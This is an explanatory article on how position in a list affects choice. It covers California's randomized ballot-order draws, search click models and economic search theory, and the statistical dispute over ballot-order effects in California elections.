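# Order and position effects in ballots, search rankings and option menus

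## What position effects are and how they are measured

A position effect is a change in how likely people are to choose an option, caused only by its place in the list. A candidate may gain votes by being listed first on the ballot, and a dish may gain orders by being listed last on the menu. Political scientists, psychologists and search engine engineers have all studied these effects, mostly separately and with different measures.

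Election officials in California draw lots because of position effects. *San Luis Obispo County uses Scrabble tiles to decide ballot order* (2026), from the local broadcaster KSBY, describes how county staff drew tiles at random on 12 March 2026 to make a new alphabet. This alphabet set the order of candidates for the State Assembly and State Senate in the June primary. The county's deputy director said the aim was to keep candidates from gaining any advantage because their names come early in the ordinary alphabet.

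The state drew separate letters for the other contests. In the California Secretary of State's *Results of Randomized Alphabet Drawing for the June 2, 2026, Primary Election* (2026), the alphabet begins Q, T, P, W, Z, M. Officials apply it to every letter of the surname, so the order of Campbell and Carlson depends on M and R. M came sixth and R tenth, which puts Campbell first. Monterey County held its own draw that day, and in Monterey County Elections' *Randomized Alphabet Drawing* (2026) R comes before M, which puts Carlson first. According to the California Secretary of State, the legislature introduced the procedure in 1975 in response to court rulings against ordinary alphabetical order and against listing incumbents first.

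### Which places gain

A primacy effect is a position effect that favours the options listed or read first. A recency effect favours the options read last. Some displays produce an edge advantage, which favours the options at both ends, and others produce a middle advantage, which favours those in the centre.

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, reports that restaurant dishes do better at the beginning or end of the menu, while people taking multiple-choice tests favour answers in the middle. Shoppers reaching for a bottle on a supermarket shelf also favour the middle. On ballots, the first position is best. The best position therefore depends on the type of display, and a finding about one type may not apply to another.

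Part of the difference lies in whether people see all the options together (simultaneous choice) or one after another (serial choice). Police line-ups exist in both forms. *Line-Up Image Position in Simultaneous and Sequential Line-Ups* found that witnesses were more likely to select the first face in a serial line-up than the faces in places two to eight.

A written list falls somewhere between simultaneous and sequential presentation. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, Bar-Hillel (2019) describes expecting diners to favour the middle of a menu, as people do with identical goods on a shelf, but finding a small but persistent advantage for items at both ends. She concluded that people see a menu all at once but take in its items one at a time because they have to read them, so an item's position on the page affects when they consider it. The same holds, at least roughly, for search results.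 In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google and found that on average they read from top to bottom.

### A low place is not an omission

Readers can reach the last item in a list with some effort, but they can't choose an item that the list leaves out. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018), a study of eBay's search engine, uses "presentation bias" for the fact that users can click only on what they see, and "position bias" for their greater tendency to click on items placed higher.

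Readers can partly make up for a bad order, but not for a missing item. Joachims and colleagues showed one group of students Google's results (typically ten) in reverse order. These students looked at more results than the group with the normal order, and the average rank of the result they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66. They compensated only partly, since they made 0.64 clicks per query, compared with 0.80 for the normal order. The groups were tiny, with usable eye-tracking data from five people who saw the reversed order and six who saw the normal one.

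The distinction between an item's position and its presence matters less in a very long list, where an item that hardly anyone reaches will do little better than one that is absent. It still matters for measurement, because a test of position has to keep the same options and change only their order. If an option drops out, the results combine the effect of the new order with the effect of removing that option.

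### Why popularity at the top proves little

People who make lists tend to put good options first. Search engines sort results by estimated relevance. According to the MIT Election Lab, some American states list incumbents first on the ballot, or the party that won the most votes in the last election for governor. Incumbents listed first would often win even if order had no effect on voters. The correlation between rank and success therefore combines the effect of position with the effect of whatever earned the option that position, and data from a single fixed order cannot separate the two.

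A hypothetical example shows how swapping two search results can help separate the effect of position from the appeal of each result. Result A appears at rank 1 and result B at rank 2. Their click-through rates, the percentage of page views that end in a click on each result, are 30% for A and 15% for B. These rates could mean that A is twice as attractive as B, or that the top position doubles the clicks on any result. When engineers swap the two results and change nothing else, B gets 22% at rank 1 and A gets 20% at rank 2.

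| Clicks per 100 views | At rank 1 | At rank 2 | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Result B | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| A's lead over B in the same place | 8 | 5 | |

Each of the two upper rows shows one result at both ranks, so the difference across the row is the position effect, which is 10 clicks for A and 7 for B. Each column compares the two results at the same rank, so the difference down the column is quality, meaning whatever makes people prefer A when rank is equal. The original gap of 15 clicks can be split in two ways. Moving A down to rank 2 loses 10 clicks, and replacing it there with B loses another 5. Alternatively, replacing A with B at rank 1 loses 8, and moving B down to rank 2 loses 7. Position accounts for between about half and two thirds of the gap, and quality for the rest. At the same rank, A draws about a third more clicks than B, compared with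 twice as many in the original order.

Swapping A and B moves A down but also puts B above it, so the test measures the combined effect of both changes. This matters because Joachims and colleagues found that the quality of the surrounding results influences clicks. The difference could also be due to chance if the sample is small. With only 100 views of each order, the margin of error on A's loss of 10 clicks would be about 12 clicks either way, so there might be no effect. With 10,000 views of each order, the margin would fall to about 1.2 clicks per 100 views.

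Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, put the problem of the single fixed order into algebra. They study a kind of model, common in the industry, in which the log-odds of a click (the natural logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) are a sum of two numbers:

log-odds of a click = θ (for the rank) + γ (for the result)

Before the swap, the log in the example gives two equations with four unknowns, two θs and two γs. The sum of θ and γ is −0.85 for A at rank 1 and −1.73 for B at rank 2. Adding any amount to the θ of rank 1 and subtracting the same amount from the γ of A leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. More data from the same order would not help, because every new view repeats the same two equations. The swap supplies the missing equations. The advantage of rank 1 over rank 2 is 0.54 when calculated from A's clicks and 0.47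 from B's, and the model's estimate would fall between the two.

Position effects can be measured without showing every result at every rank. If one result has appeared at ranks 1 and 2, and another at ranks 2 and 3, we can use the two together to compare ranks 1 and 3. Hager and colleagues also prove that exact swaps are unnecessary when sufficiently similar results appear at different ranks, though the answer is then approximate and depends on the assumption that similar results have similar appeal.

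Software now orders most of the lists people read on screens, and much of it learns from clicks on earlier orders. Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and colleagues, in *nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position*, describe the resulting loop at Amazon, in which the models often overestimate items that had prominent places and show them more often, at the expense of better items lower down. AI systems that write answers and shortlists also order options for people, and they pick from lists themselves. *Fragile preferences* found that the picks of several language models shift with the order of the options.

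### Chance, turns and accidents

Randomisation assigns positions by chance. Over many draws, strong and weak options land at the top equally often, so any remaining difference between the top and the rest must come from position. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered a major search engine's rankings on a large scale to see how clicks would change. A full shuffle is the cleanest version but the worst for users, who get bad results while it runs. Milder versions swap two neighbouring results or, as in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), move a result from a random rank to the top.

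A simpler method is to make the options identical, so that quality cannot differ. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* describes the best-known case, a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and people tended to prefer the pair on the far right. This method is less realistic, since people with no other reason to choose may rely on position far more than people who have one.

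Rotation puts each option in each position on an equal share of the ballots or screens. California rotates the names for statewide offices through its 80 Assembly districts. The candidate who leads in District 1 drops to the bottom in District 2, and everyone else moves up one. With four candidates, each leads in 20 districts. A random draw without rotation gives every candidate the same chance of getting the advantage of first place, but does not divide that advantage among them. KSBY's *Random alphabetical drawings determine general election ballot listings* quotes San Luis Obispo's clerk-recorder on an earlier draw: "The fairness comes out of the randomness." But names for the state legislature do not rotate, so whoever wins the draw in a county keeps the top place on every ballot there. Rotation is limited as a research tool because the names move in a fixed circle. A candidate almost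 always follows the same rival, so researchers cannot fully separate the effect of that neighbour from the effect of position.

Researchers often cannot set the order themselves, so they look for a natural experiment, in which chance or a rule assigned the positions for some other purpose. California's ballot-order lottery, which officials hold for fairness, is one example. Search companies have another in their archives, which typically hold data from more than one ranking system, with the same page at different ranks. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) uses those differences instead of deliberate swaps, a method called "intervention harvesting". The method requires that the choice of system be unrelated to what the user was looking for. If one system handled the easy searches and another the hard ones, differences in clicks could come from the searches rather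 than from position.

### Units that do not convert

Even well-measured effects cannot be compared directly when they are reported in different units. The effect in the swap example can be correctly measured in three ways. In percentage points, the top place adds 10 to A's click rate and 7 to B's, so A seems to gain much more. In relative terms, A gains 50% and B 47%, which is almost the same. In odds (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click), the top place multiplies A's odds by 1.71 and B's by 1.60.

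Position effects are hard to compare mainly because options start from different levels. Doubling the odds lifts an option from 50% to about 67%, a gain of 17 points, but lifts an option from 2% to just under 4%. Menu studies that report relative popularity are also hard to compare, because "a quarter more orders" may mean one extra plate or fifty. Clicks differ from votes because one candidate's gain in vote share is another's loss, while total clicks can change because people can click on nothing. In the example, the page drew 45 clicks in the original order and 42 after the swap.

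Election studies summarized by the MIT Election Lab measure position effects in further units. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy found that George W. Bush's share of the 2000 presidential vote in California was almost 10 percentage points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. Meredith and Salant found that candidates for California city councils and school boards who were listed first won office four to five percentage points more often than expected. These two figures can't be compared directly because the first is a change in vote share and the second a change in the chance of winning, and how much one affects the other depends on how close the race is. Moving two points of the vote from the leader to the runner-up would reverse a 50.5 to 49.5 result but not a 60 to 40 one. Koppell and Steen counted contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary and found that in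 almost 90% of them candidates did better in first place than in any other position. This count shows the direction of the effect, and it can be high even when each gain is small.

Studies also differ in what they compare first place with. Some use last place and others use the average of all the other places. The MIT Election Lab notes that the vast majority examine only the effect of being listed first. First place can have a large advantage over last even when there is almost no difference between first and second.

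## Why an option's place can change the choice

How fast an option's chances fall as it moves down a list depends on how the reader uses the list. Someone who takes the first acceptable option favours the top places. Someone who reads to the end and then decides from memory may favour both ends, and someone else may treat the order as a recommendation. Economists, psychologists and search engineers have modelled these habits. Several of the models produce the same primacy effect, so that effect alone is weak evidence for any one of them. Researchers have to test the models' other predictions to tell them apart.

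### Stopping at the first good option

Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough instead of comparing all of them. The idea comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon, and Rubinstein and Salant (2006) formalize it in *A model of choice from lists*. The chooser has a ranking of all the options and a threshold. She goes down the list and takes the first option at or above the threshold. If none reaches it, she takes the last option.

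Suppose each of five equally good candidates has a 30% chance of being acceptable to any given voter, independently of the others. The first candidate gets 30% of the vote. The second can win only 30% of the 70% who rejected the first, or 21%. The third gets 14.7% and the fourth 10.3%. The fifth gets all of the 24% who rejected the other four, including those who find nobody acceptable. So satisficing, which people usually use to explain a primacy effect, can also favour the last place, most strongly when few options are acceptable. If voters who find nobody acceptable leave the contest blank, the fifth candidate gets only 7.2%.

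Satisficing also limits the effect of order, because a satisficer never chooses an unacceptable candidate over an acceptable one, wherever the two are listed. A satisficer also never skips an acceptable name for a better one further down, so evidence that voters often do this would count against the model.

According to Kellogg Insight's *First Among Equals?* (2010), Meredith and Salant compared satisficing with their results from Californian local elections and concluded that it does not account for the whole advantage of the first candidate. Candidates in the middle of the ballot lost the most, winning 2.5 percentage points less often than expected. If the chance of being chosen shrank with every step down, those at the bottom should have lost the most. The fallback to the last name could explain this, but only if many voters who found no candidate acceptable voted anyway. Salant said "there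 is something else going on here", and that they could not identify it from the data.

### The cost of reading one more name

Simon's rule takes the threshold as given. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, instead derive the stopping point from the effort of reading. In their cognitive-cost model, a voter considers the names in printed order, and each name costs some effort. She stops and votes when

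p × (expected gain from considering the next candidate) < c

where p is the chance that her single vote decides the election and c is the effort of weighing up one more candidate. (The article's own sentence has the voter stop when the benefit "exceeds" the cost, which must be a slip, since the predictions follow only from the opposite.)

Taken literally, the model implies that hardly anyone would read a second name, because p is minute in any large election. It is more useful for comparing contests. Ho and Imai assume that differences in p between races are too small to matter and concentrate on c, which they expect to be higher when there are more candidates and less information about them. Order should therefore matter more for minor candidates than for major ones, and more for obscure offices, in off-year elections and on ballots without party labels. The model rules out an advantage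 for last or middle place, because reading each further name only adds effort. It also ignores voters who think the order is informative.

Bain and Hecock proposed in the 1950s that the last names on a ballot benefit because they are freshest in the voter's mind, and Bagley suggested that names in the middle have an advantage. Miller and Krosnick attributed the first name's advantage to voters' habit of looking for reasons to support a candidate rather than reasons to oppose one. Voters who do this are likely to find something in favour of whomever they consider first.

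Ho and Imai judged California's election results largely consistent with their cost model, but also with partisan cue theory. On that theory, uninformed voters rely on party labels, and order sways them only when the labels are missing or, as in a primary, all the same. Both accounts predict large effects in primaries and nonpartisan races, so finding them there doesn't show which account is right. A better test would compare nonpartisan races that differ only in the number of candidates, because the cost model predicts a larger effect on the longer ballot, while cue theory gives no reason to expect one.

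### Two models of a click

Search engineers face a similar problem with better records, because they can see which result a person clicked and which results stood above it. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, set out the two classic models. The first, the examination model, multiplies two probabilities:

chance of a click = β (for the place) × α (for the result)

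Here β is the examination probability, the chance that a reader looks at the result in a given place. α is the chance that a reader who has looked at a result clicks on it, which depends on how relevant it seems from its title and summary. The model assumes that nobody clicks without looking, and that the chance of looking depends only on the place. If everyone looks at the first result, β is 1 there, and a result's α is the click-through rate it would have at the top.

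In the cascade model, the reader goes down the page like the satisficing voter, clicks on the first result that looks good enough and never comes back. Unlike the voter in Simon's rule, she may also reach the end and leave with nothing. If every result has the same attraction a, meaning the chance that a reader who sees it clicks on it, then

chance of a click at rank k = a(1 − a)^(k−1)

The second factor is the chance that the reader has rejected everything above. With a = 0.3, five identical results get clicks from 30%, 21%, 14.7%, 10.3% and 7.2% of readers, and the remaining 17% click on nothing.

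The examination model can reproduce these figures exactly with a relevance of 0.3 and examination probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and 0.24. The models' predictions differ when a much better result, with an attraction of 0.9, replaces the top one and the other four stay the same.

| Rank | Five identical results, either model | Better result at the top, examination model | Better result at the top, cascade model |
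|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.010 |

In the examination model, the lower results get as many clicks as before because their positions have not changed. In the cascade model, their clicks fall by six sevenths because only a tenth of readers now get past the first result.

Chapelle and Zhang found a real case of this kind in British search records. When www.myspace.com stood first for the query "myspace", 97% of searches led to a click on it. When it stood second, below the British version of the same site, only 11% did. On average a result drew about twice as many clicks in first place as in second, so a model that gave each place a fixed effect predicted only 21% for first place. Their own model, which takes account of the result ranked above, predicted 95%. They found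 this example by looking for large errors, so it doesn't show how often a place-only model fails. Craswell and Taylor found that a cascade model best explained clicks in the early ranks of a major search engine.

The cascade model is also too strict. People often click on several results or on none, and Chapelle and Zhang had to discard every search without exactly one click before they could test it. Their extended model adds s, the chance that the page behind a link satisfies the person who clicked, and γ, the chance that a reader who is still unsatisfied carries on. With identical results, each place gets γ(1 − as) times the clicks of the place above. If a = 0.3, s = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 (the value of γ that best fitted their data), this factor is 0.765, so clicks fall off more slowly than in the pure cascade, where it is 0.7. When s and γ are both 1, the extended model is the same as the cascade.

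In the repaired model, everyone still reads from top to bottom. Chapelle and Zhang removed the roughly 3% of recorded searches in which people clicked in some other order. The share of people who read out of order is probably higher, since click records miss anyone who looks at the fourth result before the second and clicks on only one of them. Engineers no longer have to assume a single kind of reader. *CLAX* (2025), a software library for click models, can fit a mixture of several models to the same data.

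### Costs and beliefs

Click models describe how far people read, but not whether reading further is worth the effort. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) works out what a perfectly calculating searcher would do. The searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains an unknown reward, though she knows the odds of each possible reward. She can open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only the best reward she finds.

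Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, the certain reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Without delays or interest, which his full version includes, z is the number that solves

c = expected value of max(x − z, 0)

where c is the cost of opening the box and x the reward inside. The cost must equal the average amount by which the box would improve on z, counting zero when it would not. Pandora's selection rule is to open next whichever closed box has the highest z. Her stopping rule is to quit once the best reward found so far is higher than the z of every box still closed, and her choice rule is to take that best reward.

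Weitzman illustrates the rules with a research department choosing between two technologies. The first costs 15 to develop and yields savings of 100 or 55 with equal chances. The second costs 20 and has a one in five chance of yielding 240, otherwise nothing. The first has a higher average yield, 77.5 against 48. But ignoring interest, its reservation value is only 70, compared with 140 for the second, so the department should try the second first. It can stop if that technology succeeds and still develop the other if it fails. Weitzman's own calculation, which includes interest and a longer wait for the second technology, gives the same order.

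Position is not part of these rules. If all the boxes have the same cost and the same odds, Pandora has no reason to prefer starting at the top. Position can affect her search only by changing the cost or the odds. In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) distinguish a position-specific search cost, the extra effort of reaching and inspecting an item lower in the list, from a position-specific belief, the expectation that higher items are better.

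In Weitzman's search model, an option that yields a reward R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation value of z = R − c/p, where c is the effort of inspecting it. If a shopper thinks a product near the top of a page has a 50% chance of being worth 100 to her, and inspecting it takes 10 units of effort, its reservation value is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80. Moving the product near the bottom could lower that value by increasing the effort or by making her think the product is less likely to be worth 100. These two effects are hard to separate because either can produce the same drop.

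| Product near the bottom | Effort c | Believed chance p | Reservation value z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching it takes twice the effort | 20 | 0.50 | 60 |
| She thinks low places hold worse products | 10 | 0.25 | 60 |

A shopper who has already found something worth 70 would inspect the product near the top, but not near the bottom, in either case. Since the selection and stopping rules use only z, a record of what she opened and when she stopped cannot show whether the effort doubled or her expectations halved. The same ambiguity appears in the more general formula that Fong and colleagues use for a product at rank r:

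z = a + μ(r) + σ(r) × ζ(c(r)/σ(r))

In this formula, a is what the shopper can see before clicking, μ(r) and σ(r) are the average and spread she expects of what she cannot yet see, c(r) is the cost, and ζ is a function that falls as the cost rises. A lower place can reduce z by raising c or lowering μ.

Shuffling the products can establish that position affects choice, but it can't show why, because shoppers who don't know about the shuffle still bring expectations from sorted lists they have used before. Fong and colleagues suggest imagining a list with the worst products first. People would keep starting at the top if the position effect comes from effort, but would gradually learn to start at the bottom if it comes from a belief that better products are listed first. A quicker test is to tell people that the order is random. Fong and colleagues did this in a laboratory experiment and found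 that both effort and belief contributed.

Whether shoppers pick top-ranked products to save effort or because they trust the ranking matters for self-preferencing, in which a platform places its own offers above rivals' for its own benefit. Scrolling takes the same effort whatever the ranking, so a platform that moves worse products to the top can keep steering people who find scrolling tiresome. If shoppers rely on trust instead, the advantage of a top position should shrink as they learn that the products there are worse, though they may buy some poor products in the meantime.

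Weitzman's assumptions fit some lists badly. He assumes that the boxes' contents are unrelated, but in a list sorted by quality, a poor first result lowers expectations for everything below it. He also assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking what is inside, but a voter can mark a name without knowing anything about the person. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that allowing the searcher to take an unopened box can change both the best order of inspection and the point at which to stop.

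### Reading a high place as a recommendation

Trusting the top of a list is often sensible. Fong and colleagues cite research on the travel site Expedia, where the default order tends to put hotels with better locations higher. Shoppers learn about a hotel's location only after clicking, so starting at the top saves them effort.

Suppose two hotels look equally good on the results page and a traveller always books the first. If the site puts the better hotel first four times out of five, she books the better one 80% of the time. If the site orders them at random, she books the better one half the time, which is no worse than she would do with any other method. If the site sells the top place and the worse hotel buys it four times out of five, she books the better one 20% of the time and would do better to toss a coin. She behaves the same way in all three cases, so a site that has earned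 her trust by sorting honestly can exploit it until she notices the change.

Ballot order can also carry information. Ho and Imai point out that many states list major-party candidates earlier, so a voter there could reasonably take a high place as a sign of a serious contender. When a lottery sets the order, a candidate's place carries no such information. If the order effect comes from this kind of inference, it should shrink among voters who know about the lottery, but knowing should make no difference if the effect comes from the effort of reading.

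### How much order can matter to a consistent chooser

Rubinstein and Salant describe a reader who takes account of places in this way as having a preference over pairs, each made up of an option and its place. She treats a hotel in first place and the same hotel in sixth place as different things. She may be systematic in her choices, and they call her "rational", in quotation marks.

Rubinstein and Salant then ask how much order can matter under a stricter test of consistency, which they call partition independence. A chooser passes if, wherever the list is cut in two, picking from each part and then choosing between the two winners gives her the option she would have picked from the whole list. This is equivalent to requiring that removing an option she did not choose never changes her choice. They prove that a chooser passes only if she has a fixed ranking, possibly with ties, and takes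 the best option available. Order matters only when several options tie for best, and a fixed rule for each level of quality then determines whether she takes the first or the last of them. For example, an employer passes if she grades all the applicants and hires the first interviewed among those with the top grade.

Satisficing also passes the test that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. A satisficer in effect sorts options into two grades and takes the first acceptable one, or the last on the list if none is acceptable. A reader who gives options credit for high places generally fails. Suppose she adds 4 points to whatever is in first place, 3 to second place and nothing to third, and the list is X, Y, Z with merits of 5, 12 and 14. The totals are 9, 15 and 14, so she picks Y. If X is removed, Y and Z each move up one place, the totals become 16 and 17, and she picks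 Z. If she had seen X removed, she would have had no reason to think better of Z, but a reader who sees only the shorter list cannot know why Z is second.

In another of their examples, a chooser reads the whole list, keeping a current favourite in mind and replacing it only if a later option is better by some margin. If the options are equally good, she always ends up with the first. A primacy effect is therefore not proof that people stopped reading early, and only evidence about what they looked at can show whether they did.

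Rubinstein and Salant also asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with room for one more article. Seven arbitrarily numbered papers were waiting, and they had time to read only three. The students chose as follows.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would read it | 79% | 61% | 54% | 39% | 14% | 20% | 34% |

About 39% of the students picked the first three papers, as a top-to-bottom reader would, and 19% picked the first, the middle and the last. The cascade model cannot produce the rise at the end, because in it nobody reaches paper 7 without passing paper 5. The question was hypothetical and told the students in advance how many papers they could read, which must have encouraged them to spread their choices. Still, a manager with forty applications and an hour to spare is in much the same position. Rubinstein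 and Salant add that if the list grew from seven papers to nine, the fifth would be in the middle and might get more readers than before, despite the extra competition.

### Menus, shelves and ballots

Position can affect a choice even when people do not read down a list, as when they reach for a cereal box. In *Location, Location, Location* (2011), Bar-Hillel surveyed the evidence and found that the most common position effect was an advantage for options in the middle. In her 2015 review, she tries to explain why the best position varies by asking whether people must take in the options one at a time and whether the outcome depends on someone else's choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* summarises the answers.

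Choosing a box from a shelf involves no reading and no other player. The middle boxes are easy to reach, and people may also regard them as more representative of the whole display. Diners do have to read a menu, and they may favor the first and last items because people recall the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle. But memory may matter less with a menu, because a diner still holding it can look at the middle again.

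Multiple-choice tests also require reading, yet the middle answers are chosen most often. Bar-Hillel explains this as a game of hide-and-seek. Question writers tend to put the right answer in the middle because the ends feel too conspicuous, and students who are guessing look for it in the middle too. Guessers can exploit any placement that isn't random. When people want to find each other, they favor conspicuous places instead. The economist Thomas Schelling asked Yale students where and when they would go to meet someone in Manhattan if they hadn't agreed on a time or place, and most chose noon at the Grand Central information booth.

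Ballots fit the scheme less well. Voters read them, so if they vote for the candidate they prefer, it predicts an advantage for both the first and last names. But *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* reports that first place is best. The effort of reading could explain the difference. A diner has good reason to read the whole menu, but a voter who has barely heard of an office may stop after a few names, and the last name gains nothing from being easy to remember if she never reaches it. If so, the last place should do better on short ballots and in contests that voters care about.

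The explanation for shelves has met more direct opposition. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, point to choices in which reach hardly matters. In one experiment with nine products in a square grid on a computer screen, people were 60% more likely to choose the middle product than similar ones elsewhere. In another, moving the whole display to the viewer's left or right did not change the middle preference. Rodway and colleagues favour the "center-stage heuristic", a belief that the best and most popular items stand in the middle. On this account, people again judge an option by its place, but they trust the centre rather than the top.

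The two explanations give different predictions for unattractive options. If people choose the middle item because it is easier to reach, they should favour it whether the items are good or bad. A heuristic that the best items are in the middle should matter less when all the items are bad. Rodway and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Li and Epley in which people chose one of three faces or paintings. With attractive items, 26 people chose the left one, 44 the middle and 27 the right. With unattractive items, the numbers were 23, 28 and 45. The middle preference disappeared, as the heuristic predicts. But this evidence is suggestive at best, because the reanalysis was by critics of the rival theory, each group had fewer than 100 choices, and the p-value for the attractive items was 0.04. The heuristic also does not explain why the right-hand item gained. Simon's rule would explain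 it if people looked from left to right and took the last item after rejecting the others, but it wrongly predicts that people will most often choose the left-hand item when all three are attractive.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Places that gain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | The first, and also the last if people must choose and few options are acceptable | Readers often pass over an acceptable option for a better one lower down |
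| Cognitive cost | The first, most of all with many candidates and little information | An advantage for the last or middle place |
| Examination model | Whichever places people look at most | Clicks on a result change when only the results above it change |
| Cascade model | The first, with little left for results below a very good one | Lower results keep their clicks when a better result goes in above them |
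| Position-specific cost | Places that take least effort to reach | The effect disappears once people know the order is random |
| Position-specific belief | Places where people expect good options, whether the top or the centre | The effect is just as strong among people who know the order is random |
| Bar-Hillel's synthesis | The ends of lists that people read, the middle of displays they reach into, the middle in hide-and-seek | A middle preference on shelves that depends on whether the items are attractive |
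| Partition-independent choice | The first or the last, but only among options tied for best | Removing an option that nobody chose changes the choice |

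## Elections in which chance set the ballot order

Ballots are a good test of these explanations because some officials order the names by lot and voters then make real choices. California has used a lottery since 1975, longer than any other American state. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from its elections, largely because they disagree about how to analyse a lottery in which one draw sets the order of names statewide.

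### One draw for eighty districts

The election code requires officials to write each letter of the alphabet on a slip of paper and fold it into an opaque capsule. All the capsules must have the same weight, colour, size, shape and texture. Officials must shake the container "vigorously", take out one capsule at a time and read each letter aloud. The resulting alphabet sets the order of candidates' names for statewide offices in the First Assembly District, and the names then rotate through the other 79 districts.

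The draw takes place after the candidates have entered the race, so its result cannot affect who runs. Ho and Imai also checked 23 of the alphabets for signs of carelessness or cheating. They averaged each letter's place over all the draws and compared every pair of letters. The averages typically differed by 2.07 places. Fair draws would give a difference of about 1.8, and would often vary from that by as much as California's did. The draw in Russia's regional elections of March 2007 looks less fair. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, report that this supposedly random draw put the Unified Russia party first in eight of 14 regions. A fair draw would have put it first in about two, and would put it first in eight or more less than once in 2,000 attempts.

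California draws the ballot order once per election and then rotates it across districts, which makes order effects hard to measure. Suppose two candidates run for governor in 80 districts that alternate between city and countryside. The Democrat gets 60% in every city district and 40% in every rural one, and order affects nobody. Rotation puts her first in every other district. If those are the city districts, she gets 60% where she is listed first and 40% where she is listed second, which looks like an order effect of 20 points. If the draw had gone the other way, being listed first would seem to lower her vote by 20 points. These errors would cancel out over many elections, but any single election gives an answer that is 20 points wrong. A standard test would compound the problem by reporting a margin of error of zero, because it treats the 80 districts as 80 separate draws and her vote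 does not vary among the city districts or among the rural ones.

Real districts are less regular, but the problem remains. In a race with seven candidates, each candidate can lead in only seven possible sets of districts, and one draw picks the set. Ho and Imai's estimate is simple:

effect of first place = average vote share in districts where the candidate is first − average share in all other districts

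They borrowed methods for estimating the margin of error from survey research, where picking every tenth name on a list after a random start raises the same difficulty. To get more draws, they combined data on 473 candidates in 80 statewide races, from 13 general elections and eight primaries between 1978 and 2002.

### The dispute over Bush's nine points

Earlier studies, each covering a single election, had found large effects. According to the MIT Election Lab, Miller and Krosnick found that order had a substantial impact in 48% of 118 down-ballot races in Ohio in 1992, where officials rotated the names from precinct to precinct. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy then estimated a 9.5-point difference in George W. Bush's vote in California between being listed first and being listed last. They concluded that order could decide a close election even for a major office.

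Ho and Imai reanalyzed the same votes. Bush's share did fall almost steadily from first place to seventh, but so did the share of registered Republicans, which officials had counted before anyone voted. Across the districts, Republican registration and Bush's vote had a correlation of 0.98. By chance, Bush had drawn first place in districts that were more Republican. Chance had the opposite effect on Al Gore's results, and he did 4.5 points worse in first place than in last.

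Comparing first place with last uses only about 23 of the 80 districts. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the others, Bush's gain shrank to 0.97 points, well within the range of chance. They also found that Krosnick and colleagues took the size of each effect from simple averages but its statistical significance from a regression that assumes the same loss with each step down the ballot. For Gore, that regression gives a gain of 2.2 points from first place, while the averages give a loss.

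Their other objection is that Krosnick and colleagues tested seven presidential candidates separately, with a 10% risk of a false alarm each time. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. A standard correction for multiple testing ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With seven tests, the limit is 0.014 for the smallest and 0.029 for the next. The smallest p-value, which belonged to John Hagelin, who won about 0.1% of the vote, is within its limit. Bush's was the second smallest, at 0.06, which is above the 0.029 limit.

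This objection has less force against the Ohio results. If order had no effect, testing 118 races at the usual 5% level would produce about six false positives, far fewer than the roughly 57 races (48%) in which an effect was found. In 2014 Pasek and colleagues, on Krosnick's side of the dispute, published a further study of California's general elections defending a name-order effect.

According to the MIT Election Lab's summary, Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen found that some candidates in California's 1998 general election lost votes when listed first, and that candidates gained from last place as often as from first. If order had no effect and districts differed, one draw per contest would produce roughly this pattern. Grant's analysis of nearly five decades of Wyoming elections favours Krosnick's side of the dispute, since candidates gained two points or more where the law listed the prevailing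 party first. But a rule rather than chance set the order in Wyoming, so the result depends on how well Grant could separate the effect of a party's position from that of its popularity.

### What the party label changes

The combined Californian results differ sharply between general elections and primaries. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points of the vote, with 95% margins of error calculated from Ho and Imai's standard errors. For primaries, the points are percentages of the party's own vote.

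| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 (±0.9) | 1.89 (±0.6) |
| Republican | −0.06 (±1.0) | 2.16 (±0.9) |
| Green | 0.56 (±0.3) | 3.15 (±2.3) |
| Libertarian | 0.23 (±0.04) | 6.59 (±2.8) |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 (±0.6) | 3.44 (±1.5) |

For the major parties in general elections, these figures rule out an average gain close to nine points. They do not rule out a gain of half a point, or even a full point for Democrats at the very edge of the range, and some elections are decided by margins that small. King and Leigh estimated that candidates listed first in elections to the Australian House of Representatives gained about one point, which is near the upper end of the Californian range.

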